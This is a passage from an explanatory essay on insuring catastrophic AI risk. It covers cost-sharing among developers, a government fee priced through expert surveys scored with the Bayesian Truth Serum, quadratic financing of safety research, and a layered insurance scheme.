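Sharing the cost doesn't make A less careful as long as A has to spend everything it has before its rivals pay. Friedman would consider exceptions, for example if A were close to an important safety discovery and its bankruptcy would send its researchers and models to a less careful company. Such exceptions could encourage developers to present themselves as indispensable. He suggests treating the rivals' payments as a loan that A must repay, which would reduce the benefit of being rescued.

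The formula in the table also bases each developer's share of the bill on its size rather than its care. If C spent $1bn on better containment, its share would stay the same because its computing power and revenue wouldn't change. A better formula would need a reliable measure of how dangerous each developer's models were, which insurers don't have either. And as Friedman acknowledges, nobody would fear a share of A's liability if courts rarely held A liable.

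### A fee set by surveying experts

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge them for it in advance. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on the chance of each kind of disaster and the damage it would do. If the chance of a $1tn disaster was 0.01%, the fee would be $100m.

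An advance fee could even deter a developer from risking human extinction, which the threat of a later lawsuit can't do. In Weil's example of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the fee would be $80bn, more than the $50bn the company expected to gain. The government couldn't compensate anyone for extinction, so this fee would work only as a tax.

The difficulty is estimating the chance of a disaster. A government agency would estimate the damage, but Trout would get the probabilities by surveying experts, including the developers. The experts might lie or answer carelessly, and nobody could check a forecast of a one-in-10,000 event against what happened. He therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004 to reward honest answers when nobody knows the right one.

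Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. Suppose the question is whether a certain training run has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If 40% of the experts say yes, but on average they predicted that only 25% would, then "yes" is surprisingly common, and the experts who gave that answer earn more. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

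which gives +0.47 for "yes" and −0.22 for "no", because 60% said no when the experts had predicted 75%. (The full method uses a geometric average, and also rewards experts for predicting the others' answers well.)

This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen a worrying test result will suspect that some others have seen similar results. She therefore expects more people to say yes than the group will predict, since the group includes people who know of no such result. For the same reason, experts who honestly think the run is safe expect "no" to be more common than the group predicts. Each expert can therefore expect to earn the most by telling the truth, provided that most of the others do too.

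A developer has a reason to lie, because low estimates would reduce its fee. If a false answer could save it $10m, the reward for honesty would have to exceed that. Trout would instead ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The developer might then exaggerate its rivals' risks to raise their fees, so he would make sure most of the experts were independent. He would also fine people who coordinated their answers, and ban developers from polling the experts before the official survey.

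The method rewards people for reporting what they believe, whether or not they are right. If nearly all the experts underestimate a danger, they can answer honestly and still set the fee too low. Trout says studies of the method support the theory so far, but that it needs more testing.

The fee might also fail to reward safety. Trout criticizes the old nuclear fee for depending only on a reactor's power, but he recommends basing his own on effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the experts estimate the danger only for a model of a given size, a careful developer and a careless one will pay the same. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, and the experts would need to know what those were.

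Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research that helps every developer. The government would add to developers' contributions through a formula called quadratic financing, which gives a project with contributions c₁, c₂ and so on a total budget of

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If five developers each gave $2m, the government would add $40m, bringing the total to $50m, but it would add nothing if one developer gave the whole $10m. In the earlier example of a $50m testing method that saves each of five developers $20m, the formula would make the research worth funding for all of them. However, a company could also gain by disguising its money as several contributions, which the government would have to detect.

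### Combining the layers

Trout and colleagues sketched a combination of these ideas in July 2026. Private insurers, a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and the rest of the industry would each pay part of a loss, and the government would pay the remainder. In return, the government could require developers to meet security standards, disclose more about their models and help pay for the backstop. It could also give insurers summary scores, which no private tester could produce, from classified tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

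The sketch leaves the size of each layer open. Suppose the private layers together covered $100bn, far more than insurers offer AI developers now. The government would still have to pay $900bn after a $1tn disaster. Victims would be much better off than they are today, when nobody has promised them that money. But if a developer had a 0.1% chance each year of causing the disaster and paid nothing for the government's promise, taxpayers would be giving it free cover worth $900m a year.

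With a fee that matched the risk, the developer would pay that $900m itself. The $400m precaution that halves the chance of disaster would cut the fee to $450m, so taking it would save the developer $50m a year. A fee fixed at $900m would raise money for victims and might discourage the developer from running the model at all, but it would give the developer no reason to buy the precaution.

Legislators would also have to keep the fee high enough despite developers' complaints. The federal flood insurance program has long charged many homeowners less than their risk justifies, and it owes the Treasury more than $20bn. Frontier developers are richer and better organized than homeowners, and they could argue that a $900m fee would help their Chinese competitors.
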